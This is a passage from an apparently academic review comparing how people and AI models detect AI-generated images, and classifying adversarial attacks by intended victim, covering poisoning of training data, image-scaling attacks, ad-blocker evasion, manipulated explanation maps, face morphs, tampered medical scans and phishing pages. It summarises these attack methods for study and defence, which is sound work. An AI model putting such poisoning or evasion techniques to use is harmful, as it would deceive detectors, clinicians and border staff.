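|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

The criterion was close to 0 in every age group, so older participants were no more trusting or suspicious than younger ones, but they were worse at telling the pictures apart. The overall figure of 85% is high partly because 78% of the participants were under 40. If each age group had equal weight, the average would be about 79%. Kim and Kim found that people on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people on phones.

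Claude Fable 5 had a higher d′ than the average for any age group, but it called many real photographs AI. This lowered its score, with photographs and AI portraits weighted equally, to 88.6%, almost the same as for people in their 20s. An observer with the same d′ and no lean towards either answer would have scored about 96%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly lower d′ of 3.13 and a mild lean towards "real" (c = +0.44). It called 17 of the 132 AI portraits real and only one photograph AI, and its score of 92.8% was the highest in the study.

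These figures come from a single run, in which every model first saw the same four labelled examples. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five other sets of examples, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 91.9%. Its original run was its worst, so its bias towards answering "AI" was weaker with the other sets. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over those sets but scored only 84.5% with one of them. Across all 19 models, the answer changed at least once for about a quarter of the images.

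The human d′ scores also have a ceiling, because each person judged only 20 pictures. With the same correction, a perfect score on 20 pictures gives a d′ of 3.38, so the experiment could not have recorded any individual at Claude Fable 5's level. Kim and colleagues also give a figure for people in their 20s that avoids this limit by pooling all their answers. It is only slightly higher, at 2.41. The models' advantage over the average young adult therefore holds, but the data cannot show that they beat the best individuals.

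A more serious doubt is that the models may have been trained on the pictures. The FFHQ photographs are public, and the AI portraits had been online since August 2025 in a form that made it possible to work out which were which. Kim and colleagues write that if this inflated the models' scores, it would strengthen their main conclusion. That would be true if the conclusion were that models do worse than people, as the 14 models tested in June 2026 did when averaged over different example sets. But the July models did better than people, so for them inflated scores would weaken the conclusion.

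### Why other experiments find people near chance

An accuracy of 85% is unusually high for research of this kind. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.54%. Accuracy was 53.16% for images (95% confidence interval 42.12% to 64.64%) and 57.31% for video (47.80% to 66.57%). Both intervals include 50%, so neither result differs reliably from guessing. A separate calculation from odds ratios gave a detection rate of 39%, below chance.

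In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies with 13,197 participants, covering only still pictures of faces. Their average of 56.1% is close to Diel and colleagues' average, but they conclude that people do perform above chance. They also found that results varied greatly between studies, so any single average is a poor guide to how people will do on a particular set of pictures.

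People's accuracy can be low, as two recent experiments found. In Pavão's web experiment of December 2025, 165 users judged 20 pictures per session and were right 53.76% of the time. At the University of Florida, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had 2,203 students rate 200 faces each on a scale from fake to real, and the students classified 49% of them correctly. Another 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos and got 63% right. Their paper also reports how detectors did on the same material. The table gives d′ and c, calculated from the overall rates in each experiment without the correction for perfect scores.

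| Material and observer | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim's portraits, adults | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 | 0.02 |
| Pavão's pictures, web users | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Florida faces, students | 31% | 33% | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Florida faces, detector | 97% | 3% | 3.76 | 0.00 |
| Florida videos, students | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Florida videos, detector | 83% | 86% | −0.13 | −1.02 |

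The video detector flagged 83% of the fakes but also 86% of the real videos, which shows why a hit rate means little by itself. This does not prove that people are generally better than software at judging video, because Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately chose detectors that had not trained on the collection their videos came from, and they tested designs from 2018 and 2019.

Students in Florida and Pavão's users could barely tell real images from fake ones, with a d′ close to 0 in both groups. The students accepted most faces as real, whether they were or not, while Pavão's users had little bias toward either answer and called 44% of the genuine photographs AI-generated. A general tendency to trust pictures therefore can't explain all the poor results.

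Age does not explain the gap either. The Florida students who rated faces were 19.6 years old on average, and in Kim and Kim's experiment, the people closest to that age did best.

The choice of pictures is a better explanation. Pavão picked the most convincing of several outputs by hand, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues removed faces with visible faults. Kim and Kim describe no such selection, and each of their generators made one counterpart for each photograph. Diel and colleagues looked specifically for studies of high-quality deepfakes, so their average also leaves out the easy cases. Kamali and colleagues, whose experiment had 50,444 participants, found that scene complexity and human curation of the AI images both affected how well people detected them. A careful attacker will select images too, so the low figures are a reasonable guide to how well people would detect that attacker's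 images, but less so for a generator's typical output.

Kim and colleagues argue that their portraits were not trivially easy to classify, since the 19 models' scores ranged from 58.3% to 92.8%. The low scores are weak evidence of difficulty, though, because some models scored badly largely by favouring one answer. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, accepted 98.5% of the photographs as real but caught only 9.1% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits.

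The generator also matters, and newer generators aren't always more deceptive. StyleGAN2, which made the Florida faces, is several years older than ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, yet its faces were much harder to spot. This is probably partly because StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, which also supplied the real faces in the Florida experiment, so the real and generated faces would have had similar framing, lighting and backgrounds. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 worked from a written description of each photograph, and roughly two-thirds of Kim and Kim's participants said they had used a painting-like appearance as a clue. People detected 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of those from Imagen 3, and 15 of the 19 models also did worse on the ChatGPT-4o portraits.

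In other comparisons, newer generators do fool people more often. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, describes a 2025 experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which people viewed images of landscapes, architecture and interiors and detected far fewer of those generated by more advanced models. A generator's age probably matters less than how closely its images match the real photographs shown alongside them.

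Viewing time affects how accurately people judge the same set of pictures. Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random and found that they significantly affected accuracy. In Pavão's experiment, quick answers were close to chance and slower ones were more accurate, but his users chose their own pace, so careful people may have taken longer. But viewing time does not explain the differences between experiments. Kim and Kim's participants took about three seconds over each AI portrait and did far better than Pavão's users, who took 7.3 seconds per picture. The Florida students had to look at each face for at least three seconds.

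The base rate, the share of fakes among the items shown, does not explain them either. Participants in Kim and Kim's experiment saw equal numbers of real and AI portraits, and Pavão and the Florida team also used balanced or nearly balanced sets. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) varied the base rate in experiments with 2,215 participants and found no significant effect on how well people told real political speeches from fabricated ones. Fakes may be much rarer outside an experiment, in which case more of the items a person flags as fake would be real, even if their sensitivity stayed the same.

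Practice and motivation may also explain part of the gap. Kim and Kim's volunteers practised on four pictures with feedback and received a score at the end of a short test. The Florida students rated 200 faces for course credit in a session of about 100 minutes. None of these experiments varied such conditions separately, so their contribution to the gap is unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may be learning to recognise AI images as they see more of them, but acknowledge that their data cannot test this.

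### From origin to claim

Participants in most of these experiments were told to look for fakes, whereas an attacker benefits when nobody thinks to check. Many of the experiments also used strangers' faces, so participants could not draw on knowledge of the person shown. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, lists familiarity with the subject among the factors that affect detection. A forged video of a colleague is therefore a different problem from one of a synthetic stranger, because the viewer may know how the colleague talks or where they were that day.

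Testing whether people believe a claim takes a different kind of experiment. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people how true they thought various news posts were. The posts made true or false claims, and each claim appeared with either an AI-generated or a human-made image. This design separates whether the picture is a photograph from whether the post is true. They then tested the effect of labeling AI images.

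The labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images, as intended. But people also became more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants were treating how an image was made as evidence of whether the post was true, though a label only indicates the image's origin.

This makes a genuine photograph with a false caption more useful to an attacker wherever viewers expect AI images to carry labels. The Maryland photograph would correctly have no label, and some viewers would take that as a reason to believe the story about Wuhan.

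## Intended target, actual victim and method: where the two families fail to sort cases

Nobody altered the Maryland photograph, but its caption makes it deceptive, so whether a picture has been altered does not determine which family an attack belongs to. Whose answer is wrong matters more. For an image x, f(x) is the model's answer, h(x) is the person's answer and y is the reference answer. If the model and the person answer the same question, each can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

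| Outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model errs | f(x) ≠ y, h(x) = y | A classifier labels the altered bus "ostrich", and people see a bus |
| Only the person errs | f(x) = y, h(x) ≠ y | A visitor takes a synthetic portrait for a photograph, and a detector flags it |
| Both err | f(x) ≠ y, h(x) ≠ y | The visitor takes the portrait for a photograph, and the detector passes it |
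| Neither errs | f(x) = y, h(x) = y | The visitor recognises the portrait as synthetic, and the detector flags it |

The two families classify an attack by whom the attacker needs to fool, a machine or a person, whereas the outcome shows only who was fooled. When both are fooled, the outcome fits either family, and it does not show whether the attacker needed to fool both or fooled one by accident.

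The model's answer and the person's answer must be to the same question. A classifier that labels the synthetic portrait "woman" is neither right nor wrong about whether a camera recorded it, because it predicts only what the picture shows. Often no model processes the picture, so there is no f(x) and the only question is whether the person errs.

### When people supply the reference answer

Image datasets usually take their reference answers from people. This causes little trouble when researchers test only models, but it rules out human error by definition. If the reference answer y is whatever the person answers, h(x), then the two of the four outcomes in which the person is wrong are impossible, and every disagreement between a person and a model counts as the model's error.

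Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, wanted to make adversarial examples for people, so they had to decide what counts as a mistake when a person is the target. They point out that an adversarial example must cause a mistake, not merely a departure from human judgement. They give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. A hurried person may well get this wrong, and arithmetic can settle the answer. No such procedure exists for recognising objects in pictures, so they used the label people had given the unaltered photograph as the correct label, y, and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change it.

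Elsayed and colleagues also ask whether they fooled their participants or simply changed what the pictures showed. Participants saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, and people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object. The study therefore treats people's unhurried answers as correct and compares the hurried ones against them. This method cannot work for an attack on unhurried viewers, which Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge would need a better source of truth than human labels. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, notes that a researcher might be able to enlarge a perturbation until people make the desired mistakes. A perturbation that large may change what the picture shows, which would make it unclear whether people's answers are mistakes.

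The difficulty disappears when y rests on a fact that is independent of viewers' opinions. Borji allows y to come from experts or from accurate physical measurements, but not from the average person. A ruler can show that two lines are equally long even if everyone who looks at them thinks otherwise. For a photograph, the corresponding fact is what was in front of the camera. If a forger alters a photograph of a cat so well that every viewer says "dog", the viewers are wrong about what the camera recorded but right about what the altered picture looks like. Whether they have erred therefore depends on which question they were answering.

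Some pictures have no photographed subject that would determine the correct label. For example, an image generator can produce an animal halfway between a cat and a dog. The prompt doesn't determine the label either, because the image may differ from what the user asked for. Borji reproduces a well-known drawing that viewers can see as either a young woman or an old one, and neither answer is a mistake.

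In these cases, the best substitute is agreement among people. If y is the label that most of a panel chooses, a single viewer can be wrong, but the majority is right by definition. The panel may also agree that a picture shows nothing it can name. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, include a "garbage class", ⊥, for such pictures.

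### Seven hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to seven kinds of image that fit the two families badly. Several entries are open to argument.

| Case | Intended target | Who errs | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static or abstract pattern that a model labels confidently | A model, once somebody uses the pattern | The model | "Nothing recognisable" (⊥) |
| Image that people can no longer recognise, while the model keeps its label | Described as a person; more plausibly a model | Depends on the reference answer | The original label, or what the altered image shows |
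| Small edit that changes the meaning, while the model keeps its label | A model | The model | The label that a panel of people gives the edited image |
| Picture that changes when software shrinks it | Usually a model | The scaling software and the model together | What the full-size picture shows |
| Advertisement that an ad blocker misses | The ad blocker | The ad blocker | Whether it is an advertisement |
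| Poisoned training image | The model trained on it | The model, later and on another image | The correct label of the later image |
| Image with an altered explanation map | A person who relies on the map | That person, if they trust it | Why the model gave its answer, which may be unknown |

When a model confidently labels an unrecognisable image, the error seems clearly to be the model's. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used artificial evolution to make such images. Their program repeatedly changed an image at random, ran the result through a network and kept it if it had the highest score so far for some class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced static that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, labelled images with regular patterns with a median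 confidence of 88.1%.

The reference answer is ⊥, but neither network could give it, because each had to choose from a fixed list of real classes. Any label would have been wrong, so the high confidence is a more informative failure than the choice of label. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the networks with an added class for such images. When they evolved new images against the retrained photograph classifier, its median confidence fell to 11.7%. This did not protect the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

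The intended target is harder to identify. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to produce recognisable images and were not trying to fool the networks, so the pictures were not attacks when they were made. An art museum accepted some for exhibition. The same kind of picture would become a machine-centric attack if somebody presented it to a security camera in place of a face, which is one of the uses Nguyen and colleagues warn about.

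*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2022) starts with an ordinary image and distorts it until people can't recognise it, but the model still gives it the original label. The method is the iterated fast gradient sign attack with the sign reversed, so each step lowers the loss for the original label instead of raising it. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 90% of the pixel range, five steps preserved the label for over 99% of the images. Borji puts human accuracy on images distorted this much at 0%, but he tested no participants.

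He presents these images as ones that fool a person and not a model. His formal condition implies the opposite. If g gives the reference answer, the condition is

g(x′) ≠ g(x) and f(x′) = g(x),

and it follows that f(x′) ≠ g(x′). The model's answer was correct for the old image and is wrong for the new one. People can be the ones in error only if the original label still counts as correct when nothing of the original object is visible. Even then, a viewer who sees static and declines to answer has not formed a false belief, which is what a human-centric attack requires.

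In Borji's example, an attacker manipulates the image of a traffic light, and a self-driving car continues to treat the light as green. Whether the car was fooled depends on the light's actual colour, not on how a human sees it. If the light is red, the car's model is wrong, and a human driver who slows down because the colour is unclear has made no mistake. If it is still green, the model is right, and the attacker has at most made a driver hesitate.

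Tramèr and colleagues study a similar kind of image, the invariance adversarial example. The model's output again stays the same, but the change must stay within a size limit and the new image must show something that people can name. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the model still classifies it as a 3. Because the model is wrong and people are not, the case is machine-centric, even though the change is designed around human perception. The researchers made these images without using a model. An algorithm moved each digit towards the most similar digit of another class, and one researcher also made 50 images by hand in a simple editor.

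An edited digit has no camera record to show which digit it is, so Tramèr and colleagues had a panel of 40 people judge the edits. They counted an edit as successful if at least 70% of the panel members who saw it agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 40% of its range, 37% of the 100 automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

They then tested the edits on a model proven to label 87% of the standard test digits correctly under any change of this size. On the 100 automatic edits, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the panel's labels 63% of the time. On the handmade edits, its answers matched the panel's labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it treated the original label as correct even when an edit had changed the label people gave.

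A better measure of the size of a change would not easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

### Target, victim and image come apart

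Software usually shrinks a picture before a classifier reads it, and many scaling methods use only a small share of the original pixels. An attacker can replace those pixels with pixels from a second picture, which then appears when the first is shrunk. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, hid a shark in a photograph of a sloth this way. The shark appeared at 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of a classifier called Inception. Each pixel of the small picture came from four pixels of the large one, so the shark took up about 1.4% of the file's 25 million pixels. Lohn then added a boat that appeared at 224 × 224, the input size of another classifier, while people looking at the original file still saw a sloth.

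Each answer is correct for the picture that reached the observer. There is an error only if "the model" means the scaling software and the classifier together, and y is what the full-size file shows. Lohn's test on 1,000 combined images suggests that the classifier was working normally. Inception identified the hidden picture 86.6% of the time, compared with 86.9% for ordinary pictures. Lohn then switched on antialiasing, which makes each pixel of the small picture depend on many pixels of the large one. The same classifier then identified the visible picture 82.1% of the time. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) point out that these attacks would succeed even if networks could resist adversarial examples (*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*).

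Attackers can use this technique against different targets. Lohn gives the example of dissidents who post a picture that looks contentious to people but harmless to an automated censor. The people who view it are the intended audience and are not deceived. Quiring and colleagues describe attackers who hide changes to training images from anyone who looks at the full-size files. Anyone inspecting the data is then also a target, because the attack may fail if they notice the changes.

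Some attacks succeed only if people see the picture correctly. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) examined ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. A publisher trying to evade one needs the classifier to miss the advertisement but people to see it, and US rules require advertisements to be clearly recognisable as such. Fooling only the model is therefore a condition of success, not just the usual result. The reference answer doesn't depend on what anybody sees, because an advertisement is still an advertisement if every viewer mistakes it for an article. An attack can also harm people it doesn't deceive. The blocker's users see the advertisements they had tried to avoid, but they believe nothing false.

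Tramèr and colleagues demonstrate another attack, in which a Facebook user called Jerry posts an altered image next to a post by Tom. The image makes the ad blocker mistake Tom's post, which Jerry did not alter, for an advertisement and hide it.

Poisoning also puts time between the prepared image and the model's mistake. In a clean-label poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered but correctly labelled images to a model's training data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an innocuous picture that lets an attacker control how a face-recognition system later identifies a chosen person. The attacker might only have to post the picture online and wait for a data-collection program to pick it up. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) reports success rates of over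 50% for attackers who poisoned only 1% of the training set and had no access to the victim network's outputs or design.

Human labellers give a poisoned picture its correct label, and the trained model normally does the same, so the attack looks like a failure on that picture. *MetaPoison* (2020) explains that the error comes after deployment and often affects one specific picture, while the model handles other inputs normally. Classifying the attack by its outcome therefore requires looking at this later picture, where only the model errs.

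The labellers may still have been deceived about tampering. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) stresses that a clean label does not guarantee a clean sample. A labeller can correctly identify a frog in a picture while wrongly assuming that nobody has tampered with it. Whether the attacker needs this false assumption depends on whether anyone checks for tampering. The survey also describes an attack that leaves every training image unaltered and changes only the order in which the model receives them. Neither family covers this attack, because it involves no deceptive image.

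An explanation map marks the pixels that supposedly contributed most to a classifier's answer. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that the answer stayed the same but the map changed into one they had chosen. If e(x′) is the map for the altered image and e* is the map the attacker wants, they minimise

‖e(x′) − e*‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

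The first term brings the map closer to the chosen one, the second keeps the classifier's output the same, and γ sets the balance between them. In tests of 100 images with each of six map-making methods, the classification never changed.

The altered image leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the target has to be the person who reads the explanation map. Dombrowski and colleagues mention a doctor who relies on such a map for a clinical decision, but they tested no doctors, so their results do not show how often this would lead to a false belief. The correct map is also hard to define. With the simplest method, the map is the gradient of the output, and the software computes it correctly for the altered image. The doctor would be wrong to read it as the reason for the diagnosis, but there may be no agreed way to find out what the reason was.

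*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists this weakness as a property of standard gradient-based maps. An attacker with access to the model may not need to alter an image. According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), a model can be changed to produce chosen maps while all its class probabilities stay the same. The doctor would be just as badly misinformed, even though no image would be deceptive.

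### The objection from method

The altered explanation map uses a perturbation to mislead a person, which does not fit the way Yao and colleagues pair methods with victims. This leads to an objection:

1. If the victim defines a family, the attacker's method should not decide which family an attack belongs to.
2. Yao and colleagues associate machine-centric attacks with perturbations and human-centric attacks with generative models.
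3. Attackers can use either method against either victim.
4. The families, as Yao and colleagues use them, therefore partly sort attacks by method and will misplace some of them.

The table gives examples for the third premise, with a row for editing by hand.

| Method | Aimed at a model | Aimed at a person |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The bus that a classifier labels "ostrich" | An altered explanation map; a perturbation meant to change what a hurried viewer sees |
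| Generating a new image | An evolved pattern used in place of a face | A synthetic portrait on a fake account |
| Editing by hand | A 3 edited into a 5 that a model still reads as 3 | A retouched photograph |

A single kind of attack can use either method. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes how the original clean-label backdoor attack altered its training images with adversarial perturbations or a generative model. The target was the same in both versions.

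The second premise is open to challenge, because Yao and colleagues offer generative models only as the main example of human-centric deception. This objection defends their definitions, but pairing each kind of attack with a method can still mislead readers, who will tend to assume that a perturbation was meant for a machine and a generated image for a person.

Yao and colleagues could also defend the pairing by its purpose. They want to recover the attacker's tools from the picture, and perturbations and generators leave different traces, whoever the attacker meant to fool. This is a good reason to study the two methods separately, but it doesn't justify naming them after victims.

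The objection therefore counts against pairing each method with a target, but not against dividing attacks by victim. Method and target should be recorded separately. An investigator who finds a faint perturbation learns something about the attacker's method, but needs other evidence to work out the target, such as where the picture appeared and who or what was going to read it.

### The objection from "attacks on AI systems"

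Yao and colleagues place both families within adversarial machine learning, and their abstract gives the purpose of reverse-engineering them as to "safeguard AI systems". Yet when their introduction describes the harm that human-centric attacks do, it mentions misinformation and the trustworthiness of social media, not faulty models. The objection is that "attacks on AI systems" describes only one of the families:

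1. An attack on an AI system aims to make that system fail.
2. A deepfake shown to a person succeeds if the person forms a false belief, even if no AI system fails.
3. A deepfake shown to a person is therefore not, as such, an attack on an AI system.

The first premise holds if "fail" is read broadly. An attacker can also harm an AI system by stealing or overloading it, but a deepfake does neither.

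Most possible replies concern the second premise. Many platforms could screen uploads with a detector, and an attacker who has to get past one does need a model to err. But a forged video sent directly to a colleague may never pass through a detector, and it can still deceive the colleague. Another reply is that an AI system usually makes the deepfake, but that system is the attacker's tool and has done what the attacker wanted.

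A more promising reply is to count the people who rely on an AI system as part of it. This makes sense for the doctor who sees the altered explanation map, because the doctor's false belief comes from a model's output. It makes much less sense for someone who sees a synthetic portrait on a fake account, since that person is not relying on any model. Counting that person as part of an AI system would mean counting almost anyone who looks at a picture online.

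The objection holds, but it only affects the name for the two families together. "Deceptions", the word in the title of DARPA's programme, covers both without implying that the victim is always a machine. The name can matter in practice: a company listing attacks on its AI systems would be right to leave out a forged video of its chief executive, but would then have to make somebody else in the company responsible for it.

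## Attacks that must fool a person and a model at once

A dual-target attack succeeds only if a person and a model both err on the same input. For example, a fraudulent login page has to get past the filter that scans web pages for scams and then look genuine to the visitor. A forgery that needs to fool only one of them but happens to fool both is not a dual-target attack.

The success rate of a dual-target attack is

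P(success) = P(model errs) × P(person errs, given that the model erred).

The second factor is the person's error rate on the forgeries that the model missed. It can differ from their ordinary error rate because those forgeries may be harder or easier to spot than the rest.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 forged photographs of damaged cars. Its detector misses 60 of them, and a claims handler who looked at all 100 would also miss 60. If their errors are independent, the handler misses 60% of the 60 forgeries the detector let through, and 36 succeed. If they miss exactly the same photographs, all 60 succeed. In the best case for the insurer, all 40 forgeries the handler can catch are among the 60 the detector missed, and only 20 succeed.

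Most real pairs of observers fall somewhere between these cases. If a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two observers' errors, then

P(both err) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

For the insurer this comes to 0.36 + 0.24ρ, so a modest correlation of 0.3 lets 43 forgeries through. A second observer helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's.

### Face morphs in identity documents

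A face morph blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the main threat, which is that both people can travel on a passport containing the morph. The passport is genuine because the proper authority issued it. A border guard sees the resemblance and will probably let the traveller through, and face-recognition software computes a similarity score high enough to accept the traveller too.

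An automated gate may decide some border crossings without an officer. But the office that issues the passport must first accept the photograph, and both people and software are likely to check it over the life of the document. Nobody knows how common morphs are. According to Ngan and Grother, the known cases were discovered through traditional border and immigration work, and they cite a 2018 news report about activists who got a photomontage into a passport.

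NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing public test, measures the share of morphs that face recognition software matches to both contributors. It sets each program's threshold so that the program wrongly matches one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers results that Ngan presented in May 2026, which show that leading developers' programs have become much better over seven years at recognising people in ordinary photographs, but that their vulnerability to morphs has fallen little, if at all. This makes sense, because a better program is better at finding a person's features in a picture, and a morph contains features of both people.

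People readily accept morphs when asked only whether two pictures match. In an early experiment by Robertson and colleagues, 28 people who knew nothing about morphing accepted 68% of evenly blended morphs as a match for the person in the other photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, Robertson told a workshop in May 2026 that teaching people about morphs improved results by only 10 percent.

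In the largest experiment, *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) tested professional identity examiners from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees. Two specialists had removed visible faults from the morphs. In one test, 469 examiners saw 400 pairs of pictures, each with a trusted photograph and a doubtful one, and judged whether the doubtful one was a morph. Their average accuracy was 64.1%. In the other test, 410 examiners judged 180 single pictures without a reference photograph, and their average accuracy was 59.0%.

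EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary from an EU-funded project that appears to describe the same experiment, compares these scores with the 50% that a random classifier would achieve. That baseline is too low because most of the test items were morphs. In the first test, 384 of the 400 pairs contained a morph, so answering "morph" every time would have scored 96%. In the second, 120 of the 180 pictures were morphs, so the same strategy would have scored 66.7%, more than the average examiner did. Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the accuracy on morphs and the accuracy on genuine pictures, which would make 50% the right baseline. But the individual scores they report match the simple percentage of correct answers. The lowest score in the first test, 19.75%, is exactly 79 out of 400.

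On this reading, the first test mainly measures how many morphs examiners miss. The average examiner missed between 33% and 37% of them, depending on how the examiner did on the 16 genuine pairs. So few genuine pairs provide little evidence of how often an examiner would accuse an honest traveller.

| Group, with a trusted photograph to compare | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% |
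| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 150 | 63.5% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% |

Face comparison experts did best, and 12 of the 44 got more than 90% right. The length of an examiner's training in facial comparison did not significantly affect scores in this test, so the experts' lead may come more from the kind of people who take up the job than from what they learn in it. Robertson's suggestion to the 2026 workshop was to pick border staff for natural talent.

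Morph detectors are separate programs that look for signs of blending. Ngan and Grother report that detectors that examine a single picture are often very poor on morphs from software that is new to them, while detectors that compare the picture with a trusted photograph are more consistent. A leading comparison-based detector would now catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine picture in a hundred, according to Ngan's presentation.

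An average examiner misses about 35% of morphs. If the examiner worked alongside that detector and their errors were independent, the pair would miss about 10% (0.28 × 0.35). If the examiner also missed everything the detector missed, the pair would miss 28%. The two miss rates come from different collections of morphs, and neither test measured the overlap, so the rate at a real checkpoint could be anywhere in this range or below it.

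There are some signs that the errors do differ. The EINSTEIN Consortium states that a detector and an examiner together can outperform either alone if the detector's confident verdicts stand and people judge the uncertain cases, though it gives no figures. In *Crowd-powered Face Manipulation Detection*, Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022) pooled 223 participants' decisions on morphs, face swaps and retouched portraits to simulate groups of up to seven people. Because people did not all miss the same pictures, groups reached high accuracy while single examiners did only moderately well. Groups did best when more confident answers counted for more.

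Ngan and Grother give passport offices similar advice. They suggest combining checks that use different evidence, such as searching for the application photograph in a database of past applicants and comparing it with the applicant's earlier passport pictures. They also describe having the office take the photograph itself, which requires no further observer and gives the applicant no chance to submit a morph.

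### Tampered medical scans

Hospitals increasingly have both a radiologist and a diagnostic program read a scan, so someone who wants a false diagnosis may have to fool both. The best-known demonstration is *CT-GAN* (2019), in which Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used a generative network to add or remove signs of lung cancer in CT scans. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added signs and called the patient healthy in 94% of the scans with signs removed. A screening model was wrong about every tampered scan.

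Because the model always erred, the first factor in the formula is 1 and the joint success rate equals the radiologists' error rate, 99% or 94%. Warning the radiologists helped, but they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. The warning helped less with removed cancer because a suspicious reader can examine an added growth for faults but has nothing obvious to examine when a growth has been removed.

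In 2021, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues published a similar test on mammograms. Their altered images changed a computer model's diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases that the model had got right. Five radiologists who looked for tampering recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. If the errors were independent, between 20% and 49% of the images would have fooled both the model and a radiologist. But the two error rates measure different things, since the model gave a diagnosis and the radiologists judged whether the image was authentic. A radiologist who misses the tampering may still doubt the diagnosis for other reasons, such as the patient's history.

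*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* includes some of this context in its test. Four radiologists with between 4 and 20 years of experience judged real and synthetic X-rays one at a time. They knew each patient's age, sex and disease, along with a relevant finding, but not how many of the images were synthetic. However, the task again tested whether they could identify an image's origin rather than whether it would lead them to a wrong diagnosis, which is what harms a patient.

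The model's factor also needs a baseline. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an evaluation by Huppertz and colleagues of GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that newer systems have long since replaced. Given 206 genuine clinical images without any context, GPT-4V listed the correct diagnosis first in only 8.3% of cases. A forger would seem to fool such a model nearly every time, but the model would almost always have been wrong without the forgery. The mammogram experiment avoids this problem because it counts only the cases that the model had diagnosed correctly before the change.

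### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company to get visitors to type in their passwords. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, point out that such a page must fool its visitors as well as get past a filter. Earlier researchers who attacked phishing filters mostly didn't check whether the altered pages would still fool people.

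Yuan and colleagues trained a filter that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways and kept only those that the filter missed. They also took real phishing pages from a set that had got past a security company's filter in July 2022. The laboratory filter analyzed a page's code, whereas the company's filter measured how closely the page looked like a known brand's site. Therefore, only the pages from the company's set had fooled a model that, like a visitor, relies on a page's appearance.

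A total of 470 people took part in two studies of 235 each. They all knew that the study was about phishing, and each rated 15 screenshots, seven of which were legitimate.

| Phishing pages | Filter they had passed | People caught | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | None | 51% | 49% |
| With added typing errors | Laboratory filter | 85% | 15% |
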